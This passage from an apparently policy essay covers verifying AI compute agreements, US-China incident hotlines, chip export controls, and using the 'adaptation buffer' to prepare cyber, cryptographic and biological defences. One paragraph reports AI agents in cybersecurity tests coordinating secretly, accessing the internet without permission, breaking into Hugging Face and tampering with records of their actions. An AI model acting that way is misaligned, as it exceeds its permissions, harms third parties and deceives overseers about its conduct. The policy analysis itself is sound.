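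The next table sets out the main methods. The entries on readiness are rough judgements.

| Method | What it can reveal | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales records and chip counts | How many chips a country has | Smuggled and home-made chips | Usable now |
| Satellites and electricity data | Large data centres | They do not show what the chips compute | Usable now |
| Security features in chips | What work a chip has done | The owner can tamper with the hardware | Needs development and testing |
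| Devices that measure data traffic and power | Whether chips are working together on a large training run | Both sides must trust the device | Needs development and testing |
| Re-running samples of declared work | Whether the records are true | It could expose secrets | Early research |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden projects | Few people may know, and they may be afraid | Usable now, but unreliable |

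An inspector could use traffic monitors to detect a large training run without reading any of the data. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange enormous amounts of data, while answering customers' questions requires much smaller groups of chips. Detection is getting harder because models now learn partly by attempting tasks over and over, which looks much like ordinary use.

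Inspectors can catch false records with little work by re-running a random sample of a country's computing work. If the country misreports 2% of that work, re-running 200 randomly chosen pieces gives a 98% chance of finding at least one false entry, and re-running 50 gives a 64% chance. Six independent detection methods that each had a 40% chance of exposing a violation would together expose it 95% of the time, but the extra methods would add nothing if one trick defeated all six.

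None of this detects an undeclared data centre. If 150,000 chips were missing, they would draw roughly 210 megawatts, which is hard to hide in one place. If they were spread over 50 sites, each site would need about four megawatts, no more than many ordinary data centres, though splitting them up would make it harder to train a very large model.

Confidentiality is the other obstacle, since no government wants foreign inspectors reading its best algorithms. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI inspector could examine the code on site and report only whether the project complies. Both countries would have to trust the inspector, so they would probably need to build and test it together.

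The parts that rely on new hardware are not ready. Baker and colleagues say that some of the technology has yet to be built or tested against determined cheating, and in September 2026 Chan and colleagues were still urging governments to fund the research. Governments should fund this research before they agree on a treaty. Counting chips can begin now, and it gets harder with each year that sales go unrecorded.

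### Hotlines, incident reports and the US-China talks

Confidence-building measures are smaller steps that make misunderstandings less likely. Chan and colleagues recommend that countries share information about incidents and agree on how to report early warning signs. They also want governments to make clear whether and how they would try to stop another country from rapidly expanding automated AI research.

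Incident reports could keep one state from mistaking an AI's unauthorized actions for an attack by another. In one case, OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 AI agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. If they had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, Beijing might have taken it for an American attack. An early call from Washington, with technical evidence, could have prevented retaliation.

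In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a line for reporting incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House planned the next exchange for November at the latest. The line will be useful only if somebody answers it, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. The two governments should therefore agree on what counts as an incident, name technical staff on both sides, and test the line regularly.

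Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in major military actions, and that competition over AI would not affect this. The account from China's state news agency, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that the leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it.

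This commitment is progress because officials can build on it. But it is a weak limit on armed forces, because nobody outside a command post can tell whether an officer weighed a decision or approved an AI's recommendation within seconds.

The leaders also see the danger differently. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has stressed human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). China may not be racing for superintelligence in the way American companies are. CNAS finds that human-level AI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not yet the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley. If American leaders assume that China is racing as fast as it can, they could provoke the race they fear. CNAS recommends keeping diplomatic channels open. It also recommends an exercise on how the United States might stop China from developing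 human-level AI, and preparations to steal the technology if China develops it first. These last two recommendations would make the diplomatic channels less reassuring to Beijing.

### Whether chip controls calm the rivalry

Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. The new rule covers data centres outside China that rent computing power to Chinese companies, a loophole in the earlier controls. Bessent says the most advanced chip China can buy under licence is still Nvidia's second-tier H200. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts say the new limits could test the fragile truce between the two countries.

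Supporters can argue that export controls on chips make war less likely because they keep the United States from losing power relative to its rivals, and because a larger American lead makes it safer for American companies to slow down. Licences also create records of where chips are, which inspectors would need.

To Beijing, the same controls look like an attempt to cause the shift in power that a weakening state fears. In Fearon's model, China would have a motive for any attack that cost less than 4 if the controls raised America's chance of prevailing from 50% to 60% in a single period. It would have no such motive if the same change were spread over two periods. Sudden restrictions are therefore more dangerous than gradual ones that China can see coming.

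An embargo on chips can give a state a motive for war similar to Japan's after the American oil embargo of 1941. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States, and its leaders went to war partly because they expected to grow weaker as their stocks ran down. A country cut off from new chips can keep using those it has, so the embargo slows the growth of its computing power without shutting down the systems it already runs. This leaves more time for diplomacy than an oil embargo does.

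Taiwan makes the danger worse because it manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips. As long as China can buy these chips, a war that destroyed the factories would hurt both China and the United States. With less access, China would lose less from such a war, and the war would do more damage to the American lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

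On balance, the controls probably intensify the rivalry now but give the United States more time, and whether they are worthwhile depends on how it uses that time. It could offer to license more chip sales to China in return for inspections of the data centres that use the chips, which would reduce both the expected shift in power and the suspicion. The offer would be less valuable once China could make enough advanced chips at home, and inspectors would then have no sales records to follow. Bessent notes that Chinese companies have ordered few H200s as the country tries to build its own chip industry, though he thinks that industry is many years behind.

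## Defending against new means of attack before they spread

An agreement between governments would not stop a criminal gang from downloading an AI model and using it to hack hospitals. Such abilities usually appear first in the most advanced models, which a few companies control, and become widely available later. During the time in between, called the adaptation buffer, defenders can learn what attackers will soon be able to do and prepare for it.

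In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner proposed using these buffers instead of trying to permanently keep dangerous AI from people who would misuse it. A task that first needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming computer a couple of years later. Toner compares this to a world where building a nuclear weapon takes less uranium every year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Permanent restrictions on AI would likewise become more invasive and less effective.

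Toner does support temporary restrictions, because they lengthen the buffer by delaying when attackers get the capability. Better forecasts also lengthen it by letting defenders start sooner.

### How long the buffer lasts

Anyone can download and run open-weight models, so attackers can use them without a company watching. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The lag seems to be longer for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated it at six to seven months in October, and the UK's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

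Defenders may have more time than this if companies give them access to a model before its release. They may have less, because attackers can steal a closed model or bypass its safeguards. Toner warns that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

Some organisations would miss even a generous deadline. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a serious flaw in Windows. The WannaCry worm began exploiting that flaw 59 days later and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, many of which had not installed the patch.

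A simple formula shows how much the buffer's length matters. If an organisation's machines have a median repair time of *m* days, and it repairs the remaining ones at a constant rate, the share still exposed after *t* days is:

share exposed = 0.5^(t/m)

The first row of the table uses the 43-day median for fully patching a flaw. The other two rows use illustrative figures for a hospital that must test each update with the makers of its medical devices and a water company that can replace some equipment only during planned shutdowns.

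| Median repair time | Still exposed after 4 months | Still exposed after 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 43 days | 14% | 4% |
| 6 months | 63% | 47% |
| 2 years | 89% | 83% |

These figures assume that a patch exists on the first day. If software makers need 90 days to write one, a four-month buffer leaves only about a month to install it, and even in the first row about 60% of machines would still be exposed.

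During an intelligence explosion, the buffer could become much shorter. If the developers of open models also worked ten times faster, a four-month lag would shrink to 12 days. If only the leading companies sped up, the lag could grow, but defenders would face many more new capabilities at once.

Security agencies and companies already think time is short. In June 2026, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned that AI-powered cyberattacks on advanced systems may be months rather than years away (NTD, *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*). In August, more than 100 companies gave a similar warning and named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026).

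### From the first test to wide release

Using the buffer well starts with testing new models for dangerous abilities before release. OpenAI tested its Astra model and concluded that the model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity risk. The company decided to limit the model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

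The developer then has to warn whoever can fix the weaknesses that the model finds. But a fix can show attackers where the flaw was, and programmers of open-source software usually publish a fix in the program's code some time before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October that an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Software makers should therefore deliver fixes to users as soon as possible after publishing them.

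Next, defenders get to use the model themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation. The model found thousands of serious flaws, one of which had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that the model had found in a single new version of Firefox. But when Anthropic announced the project, software makers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found.

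These results show that early access helps defenders find flaws, but not that it prevents attacks. Nobody has published a comparison of break-ins at organisations with and without early access. The August letter says AI is already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), but its signatories include companies that sell AI tools for this purpose. Finding flaws faster also does little good if the people who must fix them are already overworked.

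Besides warnings, many organisations need money for repairs. Toner suggests a large programme to train the operators of critical infrastructure and help them rework their security. Such a programme could save a lot of money. In 2024 criminals broke into Change Healthcare, which processes payments for American hospitals, through a login page that did not require a second proof of identity. The attack cost its parent company about $3 billion, which would pay for almost $500,000 of repairs at each of the roughly 6,100 hospitals in the United States. A government could begin with the hospitals and water companies that have no security staff, since they would benefit least from a free AI model.

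The last step is to release the model more widely, which a developer could do once most of the important systems are safe rather than on a date chosen in advance. If the median repair takes 43 days, organisations would need about 143 days to repair 90% of their machines, which is longer than the four-month lag but shorter than the six-to-seven-month lag for hacking. Once an open model with the same ability appears, there is little point in waiting, because further delay mainly keeps the model from defenders.

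### The weaknesses in internet cryptography

Public-key cryptography lets a browser and a bank that have never been in contact agree on a secret key over an open network. It relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set but extremely hard to solve. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that tests of their unreleased models had exposed weaknesses in some of the cryptography used to secure the internet. The two companies made their discoveries independently. The mathematics itself is at fault, so these weaknesses have always existed.

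The companies had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). The public found out in stages over the following days.

| Date | Who made the announcement | What the public learned |
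|---|---|---|
| December 2 | The National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies | AI companies had found something that affects some cryptography now in use, but there was no immediate and widespread threat |
| December 3 | The NCSC | The discovery was new and valid |
| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Each company had found weaknesses separately, and the newer standards were unaffected |

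The companies have not published their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. Neither they nor the US government has named the affected algorithms. Outsiders also do not know whether the discoveries break these algorithms or only weaken some of the assumptions behind them, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026).

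Defenders could respond without those details because replacements already existed. Researchers have known since 1994 that a large quantum computer could break the public-key cryptography in common use. In 2016 the US standards agency, NIST, asked cryptographers to propose algorithms that would resist such a computer, and it published the first finished standards in 2024. These "post-quantum" algorithms rely on different mathematics, so the new weaknesses do not affect them. If NIST had started only in December 2026 and taken as long, it would have published the standards in 2034.

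Many organisations had also begun to switch to post-quantum encryption. Martin reports that it already protects about 70% of UK internet traffic, and that people whose devices update automatically will get it without doing anything. On December 2, eight large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Google, backed a faster switch in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own switch by several years, to the first half of 2027.

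That date is close to the end of the likely buffer. If open models trail by six to seven months in cybersecurity, they could match the best closed models of December 2026 by June or July 2027. They might need longer to repeat these discoveries, which came from stronger, unreleased models. But the discoveries were made some months ago, and if two companies made them separately, a third could too. Official deadlines are much later. The NCSC still wants the highest-priority systems to switch by the end of 2030, and US agencies have until 2030 or 2031 to move theirs, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

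Old equipment will be the slowest part of the switch to quantum-resistant encryption. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA has told operators of sensitive government networks to list every public-key algorithm they use and decide what to do about machines they cannot update. For systems that cannot switch yet, the NSA suggests larger versions of established algorithms as a stopgap. A security executive told Otto that critical infrastructure and other organisations short of money and staff would find the change hardest.

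The replacements may not be permanent either. Days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published separate research that slightly weakens the mathematical case for two of the new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, though it described no practical attack. NIST (2026) assessed the results and remains confident in the standards. But organisations should build systems that let them switch algorithms quickly, as NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) recommends. They can also encrypt each message with an old and a new algorithm together, so that an attacker has to break both.

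Such weaknesses are much easier to deal with before a standard is in wide use. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a candidate for a future post-quantum standard. No working system depended on HAWK. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, thinks a change of algorithms is about the best time for AI to become good at codebreaking, unless it breaks all the hard problems cryptographers rely on.

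The partial disclosure also caused confusion and alarm. Anthropic's published research and the secret discovery became public within days of each other, so many people mistook one for the other. Some feared that banks and much of the internet would be vulnerable within weeks. However, in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reports that experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) argues that panic is an expensive way to carry out a major upgrade, and that the government should brief outside cryptographers and let them speak.

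Withholding the methods was clearly right, since publishing them would have helped attackers at once. The decision not to name the algorithms is harder to judge. Naming them could have shown attackers where to look, and the main advice would have been the same. But without the names, an organisation with thousands of old machines can't tell which to replace first. Independent cryptographers who knew the details could at least have confirmed that the official advice was sound. This was possible in principle, since Anthropic had shown its earlier research to a group of outside cryptographers before publishing it.

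### Why biological defences must start earlier

Biological defences take longer to deploy than software updates because they have to be manufactured and delivered. Chan and colleagues warn that this delay could do more harm if models capable of dangerous biology arrive before good safeguards against misuse.

The buffer may already be running out. In 2025 Toner thought the buffer had begun for AI that could help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had said its models were close to being able to do this. A buffer of four months or even a year is too short to build a vaccine factory. Governments should therefore start with measures that work against many diseases, because they can put these in place before anyone knows what the threat will be.

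Early detection gives every later measure more time. Laboratories can look for unfamiliar genetic material in sewage and samples from hospital patients. If infections double every four days, detecting an outbreak 12 days earlier leaves officials with an eighth as many cases.

Protective equipment has to be in storage before an outbreak, because everyone will want it at once. The United States gave out about 85 million respirators from its national stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic and had not replaced most of them when Covid-19 arrived. Reusable respirators last for years and cost perhaps $30 each, so equipping 50 million essential workers would cost about $1.5 billion.

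Cleaner air protects people even if they do nothing. In a hospital in Lima, Escombe and colleagues (2009) piped air from a tuberculosis ward to guinea pigs. 35% of the animals became infected when ultraviolet lamps near the ward's ceiling were off, compared with 9.5% when the lamps were on. The lamps have to be in place before an attack, and fitting them in schools, offices and public transport would take years.

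Several partial measures together can stop an outbreak that none of them could stop alone. Suppose each infected person infects 2.5 others. If respirators prevent 40% of infections, clean air prevents 30% of the rest, and early detection and isolation prevent 20% of what remains, the number falls to 0.84:

2.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.84

The outbreak shrinks if each case causes fewer than one new infection on average. Without these measures, one case would lead to more than 9,000 new infections in the tenth round of transmission. The percentages are invented, and people would wear respirators less as they got tired of them, but the measures would still slow the spread while companies made a vaccine.

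Vaccines could arrive faster too. The first Covid-19 vaccine took 326 days from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence, and CEPI, an international fund for vaccine development, aims to cut this to 100 days. Barnsley and colleagues (2024) estimated that meeting that target would have prevented about 8.3 million deaths from Covid-19. To meet it, researchers would have to design and test prototype vaccines for each major family of viruses in advance, and governments would have to pay for trial sites and factories even in years when they went unused.

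### Who gets access first

Early access gives its recipients an advantage. Most of the named partners in Project Glasswing are large American companies. In the cryptography case, the US government learned first and secretly told an ally, while most other governments had to rely on public statements.

When large companies fix their software, they protect many other people, since a hospital in Kenya gets the same Windows updates as one in Ohio. But these fixes do not help organisations that rely on specialised software from small suppliers or on open-source programs that volunteers maintain. Soghoian points out that encryption depends on volunteers and underfunded laboratories. AI companies should offer early access according to how many people depend on a piece of software, rather than how large its maker is, and pay for the staff time needed to use that access.

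Governments also have a conflict of interest, because they can use an unfixed flaw for spying. WannaCry used an attack that came from the NSA, which had reportedly known about the flaw for more than five years. The NSA warned Microsoft only after someone had stolen its tools. Soghoian thinks the US process for deciding whether to keep such flaws secret is tilted towards secrecy, and would rather have NIST than the NSA speak for the government on encryption. A legal deadline for telling the software's maker about a flaw would reduce the temptation to wait.

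Sharing with rival states is harder. China would have good reason to distrust a list of defenders chosen by the United States, and the United States would not give China a powerful hacking model. But the two governments could share patches and warnings without sharing the model that found the flaws. Exclusive access should end on a fixed date, because it can give those who have it power over everyone else.

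### When no cheap defence exists

Some damage is beyond repair by the time defenders hear about a threat. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later, and new encryption cannot protect messages that someone has already copied. The mathematician Michele Mosca's rule describes the problem. If an organisation needs *x* years to replace its encryption, its data must stay secret for *y* years, and attackers will be able to break the old encryption in *z* years, then some of its secrets will be exposed if:

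x + y > z

A hospital that takes two years to replace its encryption and must keep medical records private for 20 years is already too late if anyone can break its current encryption within 22 years.

Some other defences take too long or cost too much. A large electrical transformer can take two years or more to arrive, so a grid operator cannot wait until after an attack to order replacements. It can keep spares, share them with neighbouring operators and practise restoring power by hand. Bernardi and colleagues suggest compensation for victims, spare capacity in critical infrastructure and plans for rapid repair. These measures limit the harm from an attack but do not prevent the attack, and they would not be enough against a pathogen that killed millions.

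For a threat that severe, developers should withhold the dangerous ability for as long as they can, even if this makes a model less useful to honest scientists. One company's restraint would achieve little if another published an open model with the same ability. Because the best open models are now Chinese, both Chinese and American developers would need to cooperate for a delay to be effective. The new dialogue between the two governments is a natural place to ask for that cooperation.

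Toner accepts that adaptation may fail. She is pessimistic about the world's chances if AI creates several new threats within a few years while economies and international relations are also in turmoil. Slower AI development would help most in that case.
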